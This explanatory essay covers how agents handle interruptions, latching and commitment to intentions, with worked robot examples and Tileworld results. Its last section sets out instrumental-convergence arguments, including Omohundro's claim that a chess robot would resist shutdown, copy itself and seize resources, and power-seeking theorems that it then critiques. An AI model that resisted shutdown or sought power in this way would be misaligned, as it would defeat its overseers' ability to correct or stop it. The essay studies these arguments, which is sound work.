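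An agent needs memory to resume an activity after an interruption. *Extended Ramp Goal Module* (Gaudl and Bryson, 2014) describes a guard in a video game who leaves a patrol to put out a fire, then leaves the fire to chase a thief. Both interruptions were justified, but after the fight the guard goes back to patrolling while the warehouse burns, because the signal for the fire is no longer in the program's memory. Storing every old signal would not solve the problem, because in a large game it is hard to tell which signals still matter.

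An interruption can also prevent the response it calls for. Simon points out that strong stimuli that persist may keep interrupting the activity they set off. A robot that stopped to plan a way round a crowd, and started planning again whenever somebody moved, would never get past. Practice usually reduces the need for interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a skilled rider rarely needs to, because balancing has become part of the ongoing activity. Simon identified the interrupt mechanism with emotion, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a theory of emotion in the same tradition.

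### Overriding by fixed wiring

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller whose layers all run at the same time. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it explore. Brooks lists eight levels of competence, ending with reasoning about how objects behave. He demonstrated the design in simulation in 1985, and a year later it was controlling a real robot in his laboratory.

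Brooks explains that a higher layer can read the signals inside a lower one and replace some of them with its own. The lower layer keeps running and has no information about the replacement. Prescott and Redgrave, in *Layered control architectures*, add that individual layers have no central control module either. So no part of the robot compares the importance of wandering with the importance of avoiding a wall. The designer sets these priorities in advance by choosing which signals can override which.

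Fixed wiring allows fast reactions. Simon's agent has to notice a person in its way and set its current activity aside, whereas the avoidance layer in Brooks's robot is always running. But avoidance is the lowest layer, and higher layers can override it, so the designer has to make sure they don't do so at the wrong moment. Fixed wiring also treats a battery at 28 units the same as one at 3, unless the designer adds a signal for the difference. It doesn't provide persistence either. Rohlfshagen and Bryson complain that several well-known reactive designs added latches only as an afterthought.

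*The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes plans that fall between these two designs. The agent constantly rechecks only its top-level goals, as does Edmund, Bryson's controller for simulated animals. A goal belongs at the top level if the agent must be able to turn to it even if that disrupts other work. The designer can also limit how often the agent can act on a top-level goal. For example, one of Bryson's robots ran its sensing routine 7 times a second but could talk only once every two minutes.

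### A third threshold

Rohlfshagen and Bryson added a third threshold for interruptions because their latch failed when interrupted animals looked for another source just to finish an activity.

In the simulation, the animals explored when nothing else was active. Food, water and grooming each had a store that fell by 0.1 units per time step and gained 1.1 units with each act of eating, drinking or grooming. An activity started when its store fell below δ and stopped when the store reached φ. The new threshold, ψ, applied only if something interrupted the animal.

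| Condition | Thresholds | When the animal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unlatched | δ = ψ = φ | As soon as the store is back at its starting level |
| Strict latch | δ < ψ = φ | At φ, even after an interruption |
| Flexible latch | δ ≤ ψ < φ | At φ, or at an interruption if the store is above ψ |

Suppose the post robot starts charging at 30 units, reconsiders at 60 and stops at 95. If someone unplugs it at 80, a robot with a strict latch looks for another charger, while one with a flexible latch delivers its letter. If someone unplugs it at 45, both look for another charger.

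Even without interruptions, a latch helped only if it was wide enough to cover the walk between sources. The longest walk uses 21.2 units, so a latch of 10 doesn't cover it, and animals with that latch never groomed or explored. A latch of 50 covers two such walks, and animals with that latch groomed 454 times and explored 1,414 times.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson then interrupted every activity a fixed number of times. The table gives results for latches 100 units wide, with ψ equal to δ in the flexible latches. Productive actions are acts of eating, drinking, grooming and exploring, counted over 5,000 time steps.

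| Interruptions per activity | Productive actions, strict | Productive actions, flexible | Exploring, strict | Exploring, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 | 2,037 | 2,037 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 | 0 | 1,222 |

The latch mainly affected how much time the animals spent exploring. Over 5,000 steps a store loses 500 units, so an animal has to eat about 455 times to break even, whatever kind of latch it has. In these runs the animals ate and drank between 482 and 521 times each. With five interruptions, animals with a strict latch spent almost 4,000 of their 5,000 steps finding and walking to things.

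The flexible latch worked best when ψ was equal to δ, so that the animal reconsidered after every interruption. Raising ψ three-quarters of the way to φ reduced the total under five interruptions from 2,666 to 1,923, but raising it a quarter of the way made little difference. Rohlfshagen and Bryson conclude that a designer can drop the extra threshold and have the agent reconsider its priorities whenever something interrupts it.

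This doesn't mean that reconsidering more often is always better. An interruption in these runs drove the animal away from its food, so it had to walk to another source to continue eating. The interruption therefore removed the main reason to go on eating, which was that food was within reach, whereas a noise that left the animal beside its food would not remove that reason.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson also warn that their result may not hold if interruptions are more frequent or the latch is narrower. In their other world, where sources were scattered at random and ran out, agents with a flexible latch of 100 explored nearly twice as much as those with a strict one (1,289 versus 689). With a latch of 10, flexibility made no significant difference.

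Interruptions reduce productive work even with a flexible latch. In the table, the agent loses about 300 productive actions to the first interruption and between 120 and 145 to each further one. Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe it as an important limit of their work that the time lost rises in proportion to the number of interruptions. Adding more goals will also increase that number, because some interruptions come from inside the agent, when a higher-ranked need crosses its threshold. Rohlfshagen and Bryson recommend that only a limited number of top-level goals compete in this way.

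### Needs that can't wait

All of these animals survived, because they set out for food with 200 units left, enough for 2,000 steps. Rohlfshagen and Bryson next lowered this starting threshold to 40 units and made the latch smaller. They report the following figures for death:

| Interruptions per activity | Strict latch | Flexible latch | Flexible latch, with urgent needs interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
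| 1 | 601 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 4,551 | 861 | 417 |
| 3 | 4,551 | 1,143 | 472 |

The figures probably give the average number of steps, out of 5,000, for which an animal was dead. An animal that started with 40 units and never ate would die at step 400 and be dead for the remaining 4,600. *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2008), an earlier version of the study, also includes an action for staying dead in its printed plan. If this reading is right, nearly all the animals with a strict latch starved early once they faced two interruptions per activity.

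In the last column, hunger and thirst could also interrupt each other. An animal that was eating left for water if its water store fell to 20 units, roughly the amount used on the walk. This at least halved deaths under two and three interruptions but slightly increased them under one. The improvements were only weakly significant. The threshold was a little too low for the longest walk, and an agent that is unsure of the distance or expects delays would need a higher one.

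Gaudl and Bryson let urgency build up gradually. Each activity has an activation level, and the activity with the highest level runs. At each step, a waiting activity's level rises by an amount i, and the running activity's level rises by i × µ, where µ is between 1 and 2. An activity's level drops back when it reaches its goal. If the agent marks an activity as urgent, that activity's level is multiplied by µ at every step.

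Suppose i = 1, µ = 1.5, and the robot is delivering a letter at level 20 while recharging waits at level 10. Normally delivery gains 1.5 per step and recharging gains 1, so recharging falls further behind until the robot delivers the letter. But if recharging becomes urgent, it goes from 10 to 15, 22.5 and 33.75, while delivery goes from 20 to 21.5, 23 and 24.5, so recharging takes over at the third step. An alarm that lasted only one or two steps would not interrupt the delivery.

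When Gaudl and Bryson tested this in a similar world, more of their animals survived frequent interruptions than animals with the flexible latch. But their animals groomed less, even without interruptions. Gaudl and Bryson accept that a wider latch or a different starting threshold might make up the difference. The two mechanisms differ in more than the urgency signal, so we can't tell from the comparison how much that signal contributed.

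### Leaving for something better

Rohlfshagen and Bryson used thresholds because an agent seldom knows enough to calculate whether an interrupted activity is still worth continuing. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a result for agents that do know enough. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They define an option as a course of action with three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a rule for choosing each action, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, docking could be an option that the robot can start only when the charger is in sight and that stops when the robot has docked.

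Suppose the agent normally completes each option and then uses a fixed policy to pick another. Let Q(s, o) be the future reward it can expect in state s if it completes its current option o and then follows the policy. Let V(s) be the reward it can expect if it drops o and uses the policy to pick again now. The agent interrupts o when

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent following this rule never does worse, on average, than one that completes every option. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting an option.

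The proof changes one decision at a time. Suppose that in some state continuing is worth 10 and picking again is worth 12. Let the agent interrupt its option there once, and afterwards complete every option as before. Its behaviour doesn't change until it reaches that state, and from then on its expected reward is 12 instead of 10. Since one such interruption can't reduce the expected reward, we can apply the same reasoning to the next one, and so on.

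In one example, an agent crosses an open space by heading for one landmark after another. It takes 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark, but 474 if it can interrupt and turn towards the next one early. The best possible route takes 425. In another example, a controller has to move an object from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the object to rest at 1 and another brings it to rest at 2. If the controller completes both, the object almost stops halfway and the journey takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it takes 121.

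Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent could reconsider at every step. This doesn't bring dithering back if the values are correct. Suppose the post robot is in the middle of a corridor 20 steps long, with a letter for the office at each end. Whichever letter it delivers first, it has to walk 10 steps to one end and then 20 to the other, for a total of 30. After one step west, it needs 29 more steps if it delivers the west letter first and 31 if it turns round. After two steps, the figures are 28 and 32. Each step west adds 2 to the advantage of going west, so the robot has no reason to turn round before delivering the west letter.

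### When the values are wrong

Now suppose the robot misjudges the difference between the two routes by 5 steps each time it reconsiders, and the error is equally likely to favour west or east. Within two steps of the middle, the true difference is at most 4, so the robot goes whichever way the error favours. At three steps from the middle, the difference is 6, so the error can no longer turn the robot round.

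Until then the robot is on a random walk, and a random walk takes n² steps on average to get n steps from where it started. The robot therefore takes 9 steps to get 3 steps from the middle. It then needs 7 more to reach the nearer office and 20 to reach the other, for a total of 36. Larger errors cost much more:

| Error in the comparison | Distance from the middle at which the robot stops turning back | Average steps to get that far | Average total |
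|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| 9 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 15 | 8 | 64 | 86 |

A robot that tossed a coin at the start and never reconsidered would take 30 steps. So with noisy estimates, a robot that switches whenever the other route looks better does worse than one that never switches. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that Q and V are the true values. The noisy robot turns round whenever it estimates that continuing is worth less than switching, even if continuing is actually worth more.

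Errors that change from step to step cause the harm here. If the robot always overrated the eastern route by 5 steps, it would go east, stay on that route and finish in 30 steps.

The values also have to include the time and work lost by switching. In the corridor they do, because the robot counts every step of both routes. The greedy agent in the earlier worked example spent 83% of its time travelling because it compared only its hunger and thirst and ignored the walk between food and water. Some losses are harder to see than distance. If the robot has to start sorting its letters again whenever it breaks off, the value of continuing depends on how many it has already sorted, and the theorem applies only if the robot's description of its state includes that number.

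A margin can protect the robot from its errors. With an error of 5, a robot that turned round only when the other route looked more than 5 steps shorter would never turn by mistake, and would take 30 steps. But when turning round would really save 10 steps or fewer, the robot would have only an even chance of noticing at each step. It would still react at once to a large change. If somebody cancelled the west letter when the robot was one step west of the middle, turning round would save 18 steps, and the estimated saving would be at least 13.

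The robot could instead reconsider less often. If it checked every 3 steps, it would be 3 steps from the middle at its first check, and an error of 5 could no longer make it turn back. It would again take 30 steps. But if somebody cancelled the west letter just after a check, the robot would walk 3 steps in the wrong direction and 3 back.

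## How long a planning agent should keep an intention

The robot in the corridor wasted fewer steps when it compared its two routes every third step instead of every step. Between comparisons, it kept to the route it had chosen. Philosophers call this kind of settled choice an intention, and Michael Bratman built a theory of rational action around intentions in 1987. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarises his view that an intention is a partial plan the agent commits itself to carrying out, rather than just a combination of what it believes and wants.

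Wants can conflict in a way that intentions can't. Someone may want to spend Saturday both at the sea and in the mountains, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Once they decide on the sea, the question is settled and they can plan the rest of the day around it. The plan is still partial, because they can choose a train later.

Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list the ways an intention affects an agent. Suppose the post robot intends to get a letter to the third floor by noon. It now has to work out how to get there. It rules out options that conflict with the intention, such as a charging session that would last until half past twelve. If the lift doors close in front of it, it tries again. In Bratman's theory, an agent also tends not to reconsider its intentions, so the robot doesn't rethink whether to deliver the letter every time something happens.

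This resistance is useful because thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) accept that an agent with unlimited resources might work out its best course of action afresh at every instant. A real agent can't, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its starting assumptions. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If identifying an infection for certain took 48 hours, MYCIN could not decide before then, but a physician often had to act on early evidence.

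### Three kinds of commitment

Researchers have built Bratman's theory into belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The designer has to specify when the agent may drop an intention.

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as something an agent wants to become true at some time, believes isn't true yet, and won't give up until it believes that it has come true or never will. The definition doesn't limit how much time or effort the agent spends. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a letter would keep trying for a year if it still believed that it could succeed. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop under some further condition, such as the sender no longer wanting the letter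 delivered.

Rao and Georgeff treat the future as a branching tree. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. They define three kinds of commitment, which differ in what ends an intention to bring about φ. In the table, BEL means the agent believes something, GOAL means it has something as a goal, and ◇ means "eventually".

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Formal condition |
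|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Suppose the robot has a letter for an office, and builders have bricked up the only corridor to it. A blindly committed robot keeps driving up to the wall. A single-minded robot gives up when it realises there is no way through. If the corridor is open but the sender has cancelled the letter, the single-minded robot delivers it anyway, because delivery is still possible. An open-minded robot turns back if the cancellation removes its goal. It also turns back at the wall, because Rao and Georgeff don't allow an agent to have a goal that it believes is impossible.

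To rule out endless procrastination, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom to their logic that an agent gives up every intention sooner or later. A blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. The robot at the wall would therefore come to believe that it had delivered the letter. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, which they admit is often difficult for real agents. The proof of success therefore excludes cases like the wall, where the agent would have to be wrong or keep trying forever.

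An agent might also drop an intention too early because it expects to succeed. Rao and Georgeff discuss this as the "Little Nell" problem, which McDermott described in 1982. The post robot could reason that the letter will arrive because it intends to deliver it, and so do something else instead. In their logic, a single-minded agent can avoid this mistake because it can work out that it will succeed if it keeps acting on its intentions and keeps the relevant beliefs, but may fail if it stops acting on them.

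### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

These definitions specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check whether those conditions are met. Researchers have studied this question in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by taking tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as it works, so a hole may vanish before the agent arrives, or another may open nearby.

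In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Their experiments supported commitment as a strategy. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested whether the result would hold in a more complicated world, where the agent had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole.

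Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. The most committed agent had a higher average score at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at rates from 3 to 50, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60.

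As the rate of change increased, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, deliberation uses time the agent needs to act. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a few of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly, so their scores could differ only slightly.

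In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge separated the effect of planning time from that of a changing world. Their agent could see the whole grid, which was 20 squares wide, and only had to reach holes. Forming a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80 and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious one overtook it when the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 world steps, which is about 9 to 34 agent moves at that speed. A trip between two random squares takes about 9 moves on average, so at that speed the bold agent would sometimes be walking towards holes that no longer exist.

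The cautious agent's worse performance in slow worlds is harder to explain, since replanning took no time. One possible reason is that both agents always chose the nearest hole, regardless of how long it would last. Suppose an agent is 5 moves from a hole that will vanish after 6 moves, and a new hole that will last for 30 moves opens 4 moves away in the opposite direction. The cautious agent turns round, fills the new hole and arrives too late for the old one. The bold agent fills the old hole after 5 moves and the new one after another 9. If this is the reason, the problem is how the agent compares holes, and reconsidering more often gives it more chances to choose the wrong one.

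Planning time hurts the cautious agent most. If planning takes 4 steps and the agent plans again before every move, it moves only once every 5 steps. A trip of 10 moves takes it 50 steps, compared with 14 for the bold agent. This may explain why Pollack found no speed at which commitment did harm, while Schut and Wooldridge did. Deliberation took time in her experiment, whereas in theirs the cautious agent overtook the bold one when planning was free. The two experiments measure speed on different scales, so we can't compare her 50 directly with their 28.

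### Deciding when to deliberate

A designer who knows how fast the world changes can choose a bold or a cautious agent accordingly. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could make this choice for itself while it worked. Ideally, it would deliberate only when deliberation would change its intentions, but it can't know that without deliberating. They therefore used a method that Russell and Wefald had developed for estimating whether further thought is worthwhile:

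value of deliberating = expected benefit − cost of the time it takes

The agent deliberates if the expected benefit of deliberating is greater than the loss from the delay, and otherwise carries out the next step of its plan. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that deliberation will find an action worth 4 points more than the next step. The expected benefit is 0.8 points, so the agent should deliberate if the delay would lose it 0.5 points, but not if it would lose 1.

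In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge replaced this calculation with a simple rule. The agent deliberates when

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

The estimate covers the holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects one new hole, it reconsiders only if its own hole is more than 10 moves away. If it expects two, it reconsiders only if its hole is more than 5 moves away. So the agent becomes more persistent as it approaches its hole and less persistent as time passes.

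When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than the bold and cautious agents at every speed. When planning took longer, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Fewer moves would save a real robot some battery power, though the agents' scores didn't penalize movement.

The adaptive agent also became less committed when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it benefits from replanning sooner. But each replan also takes more time, and their Tileworld rule counts the holes that appear during planning without counting that time. The rule would therefore trigger more deliberation whether or not this was worthwhile.

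The rule also needs information that many agents lack. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent the rate at which holes appear and kept it constant within each world. They proposed that later agents learn this rate from experience.

### The objection from better options

Suppose the post robot decides at nine o'clock to take a letter to the third floor before delivering anything else, and at ten past nine it can still change the order. If delivering another letter first would now be better, it seems irrational to carry on just because of the earlier decision. If carrying on is still best, a fresh comparison would give the same result, and the robot didn't need the intention. So an intention seems either to make an agent worse off or to make no difference. The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues supports this objection, because it shows that an agent with correct values never loses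 on average by reconsidering.

The objection assumes that the robot can find out instantly and without effort whether a better option exists. Suppose instead that a comparison takes two minutes, and that one time in twenty it finds an order that saves ten minutes. A comparison then takes two minutes to save an average of half a minute. A robot that carries on without checking will sometimes take a worse route, but each comparison it skips saves it a minute and a half on average. Schut and Wooldridge trace this way of counting to Good, who in the 1960s distinguished ordinary rationality from a "type II" rationality that takes into account the time and effort of deliberating.

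This reply gives the robot a reason not to look for better options, but no reason to ignore one it already knows about. If someone tells the robot that the third-floor office is closed until eleven, it learns this without searching. For such cases, Pollack's agents had an override that let an option past the filter if it looked important enough at first sight. This concedes part of the objection. An agent should switch when another option is obviously better, even after counting everything the agent would lose by switching.

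A second reply is that intentions make an agent predictable. If the robot can count on being on the third floor at ten, it can plan to collect the outgoing post there. Others can also rely on it. The recipient may wait in the office to sign for the letter, and another robot may serve the second floor and leave the third to this one. If the robot changes its order, it may save three minutes but make the recipient lose twenty.

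A critic could treat these as ordinary consequences that the robot should include in its comparison. That seems right, but it undermines the claim that intentions add nothing. Delivering to the third floor first may be the best choice at ten past nine only because the robot formed that intention at nine and others relied on it. This argument is weaker when nobody relies on the intention and no later plan depends on it. A robot can also reduce the harm of changing its plan by telling the people affected, so it doesn't always have to keep the plan for the sake of predictability.

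Intentions also help when two options are equally good, as they were for the robot in the middle of the corridor. The robot couldn't plan the rest of its round until it settled on one of the two letters.

### Keeping a goal by dropping a plan

Rao and Georgeff's three kinds of commitment can apply either to an end, such as having the letter on the third floor, or to a means, such as taking the east lift. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that treats the two differently: it is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot would drop the delivery if the sender cancelled the letter. But if the east lift became very slow while the west lift was free, it would wait for the east lift, because taking it was still possible.

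The reverse combination would suit a post robot better. It would keep the goal of delivering the letter for as long as delivery was possible and wanted, but change lifts whenever another was clearly faster. If the east lift broke down, the robot would have to drop its plan to use that lift in order to deliver the letter.

Trying again is sometimes the wrong response to failure. Rao and Georgeff distinguish a failed action from one the agent never attempted, because a failure can change the world. A thief who fails to rob a bank is in a different position from one who never tried. If the robot jams a door while trying to open it, repeating the attempt may make things worse, so the robot needs a new plan for the same goal.

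Some agent designs make this flexibility hard to achieve. In the basic control loop that Schut and Wooldridge describe, the agent first decides whether to reconsider its intentions, and it checks whether its plan still fits them only if it does reconsider. An agent that rarely reconsiders its intentions will rarely notice that its plan has stopped working. A designer could avoid this by separating the plan check from the decision to reconsider, so that the robot checks its route at every step but reconsiders the delivery much less often.

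An agent also doesn't have to be committed to the side effects of what it intends. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, need not intend the pain. The patient would have no reason to seek pain if the dentist found a painless method. Similarly, a robot that expects its wheels to leave marks on its way to the third floor isn't committed to leaving them.

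Whether an agent has dropped a goal or only a plan can depend on which goal we consider. When a Tileworld agent switches from one hole to another, it gives up the goal of filling the first hole, but it still has the goal of scoring points, which was its reason for filling that hole. Counting abandoned holes would therefore make a successful agent look unstable if it often switched for good reason.

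## Why agents would seek resources and survival

A Tileworld agent fills holes and the post robot delivers letters. Neither can do its job with a flat battery or after somebody has switched it off, so both have a reason to stay charged and running despite their different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any goal would give an agent the same reason.

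In passages quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Omohundro predicted that a robot whose only purpose is to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources regardless of the danger to anyone else. He called such tendencies drives and described them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) across a wide range of goals and situations. He listed survival, keeping the final goal unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

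### Four premises

Applied to a single agent, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that reaches into the future.
2. Surviving, gaining resources and keeping the goal would each raise the chance of achieving it.
3. The agent recognises this.
4. These reasons are strong enough to change what the agent does.

An agent has reason to seek resources and survival only if its goal concerns the future. A robot that only wanted to avoid touching anything right now would have no use for a full battery tomorrow. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions the doubt that artificial agents may not be well described as having goals and optimising them at all. He sets it aside and disputes the claim that the reasons to seek resources and survival are strong enough.

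Two philosophers question whether resources and survival really help agents achieve their goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds no general tendency towards survival among agents with random desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers two accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither can support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

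The premise about recognition mainly limits which agents the argument covers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith restricts his version to strategic and intelligent agents that engage in suitable kinds of planning. This excludes a post robot that docks because of the rule "recharge at 30", since its recharging is only a reactive sub-goal. Therefore, not every robot that keeps its battery charged counts as evidence for the thesis.

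Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goal, even though preserving it would help to achieve it. They dispute the step from recognising a reason to acting on it, but only for goal preservation.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalizes part of the thesis using Markov decision processes, models where the next state depends only on the agent's current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy assigns an action to each state. An optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible.

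Suppose the post robot can either switch itself off or enter a corridor and choose an office to stay in:

```
post room --+-- off
            |
            +-- corridor --+-- east office
                           |
                           +-- west office
```

If the robot cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, all that matters is where it ends up. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three end states:

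| Off | East office | West office | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Corridor |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

Entering the corridor is best in four of the six cases. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would give the same count, because only their order matters.

This works in general because swapping the rewards for "off" and the east office turns any arrangement in which switching off is best into one in which the corridor is best. Two different arrangements are still different after the swap, so the corridor is best in at least as many arrangements as switching off is. With k offices and no ties, the corridor is best in k out of every k + 1 arrangements.

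To work out what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. In the video game Pac-Man, a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a dead one is stuck on the "game over" screen. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

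They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can get starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

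Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The power of "off" is then 1/2, the average of one random reward. The power of the corridor is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Suppose the robot can also start by going to a lobby, where it can stay or continue to the corridor and the offices. The lobby has a power of 3/4, because the robot can pick the best of three places. But the robot should go there only if the lobby has the highest reward, which happens one time in three, because otherwise the lobby is a detour. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures to show that their result isn't true by definition.

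The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can always tell which state it is in, and an optimal policy, which trained agents rarely have in complicated environments. The result about shutdown applies to average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared only about its next reward would ignore the offices and compare "off" with the corridor, preferring "off" in half of the arrangements and the corridor in the other half.

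Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxed the assumption that policies are optimal. They found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, as long as these are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's objective can change its choice, as swapping the rewards did for the robot.

### What the count leaves out

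Counting arrangements gives each one equal weight, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad considers the problem more serious. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would turn this person into a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of assigning the values would make the person prefer a crime. But the person is no more likely to commit one, because their values came from a particular upbringing and were not assigned at random.

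He also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose pressing the off button put the robot into permanent standby, where it could count sheep in ten different ways. There would then be ten end states in standby and two in the offices, so pressing the button would be best in 10 out of 12 arrangements. If this count predicted behavior well, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding more standby states. But if any sensible agent would treat the ten states as one, we can't learn much about what an agent will do by counting states.

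A defender could reply that the differences between the offices matter to many goals, while the differences between ways of counting sheep don't. That seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that assumption.

The number of reward functions that favour a larger set of options doesn't measure how much an agent would gain from having it. If each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of k options has an average reward of k/(k + 1). Going from one option to two adds 0.167 to that average, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.009. Most reward functions might still favour the larger set, but an agent that already had nine options would give up very little for a tenth.

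### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account by considering only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. There are usually several such goals. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

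Suppose the post robot has trained only on the ground floor and finds itself on the fourth floor, next to an off switch. Its training didn't constrain the rewards for places up there, so we can rearrange those rewards in any way and they will still fit the training.

Krakovna and Kramar use the same kind of swap. They assume that the robot can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards for some other places repeatedly. Suppose future rewards count enough that repeated visits to a kitchen are worth ten single visits. If shutdown has a reward of 20 and the kitchen has a reward of 1, the robot should shut down, because 20 is more than 10. Swapping the two rewards makes the kitchen worth 200 and shutdown worth 1, so the robot should avoid shutdown. If there are n places like the kitchen, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown,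 which is 90% for nine such places.

This result also depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal at all, and that goal has to be a random choice from those that fit its training. The agent must not be able to reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent that lost reward at every step might prefer to stop.

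The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept. On unfamiliar levels, the CoinRun agent behaved as if it had learned a simple rule from the old levels, though the wrong one, rather than an arbitrary set of rewards. A post robot that had learned to stop whenever someone asked might likewise follow that rule on the fourth floor. To predict what it would do there, we need to know how it generalises, which we can't learn by counting the goals that fit its training.

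### Random desires

Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if its basic desires were random. He finds that the agent would have some biases, including one towards keeping its desires and one towards choices that leave it more options later. These are only biases, and he disputes how strong they are. He finds no bias towards survival, and says we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will act to promote it.

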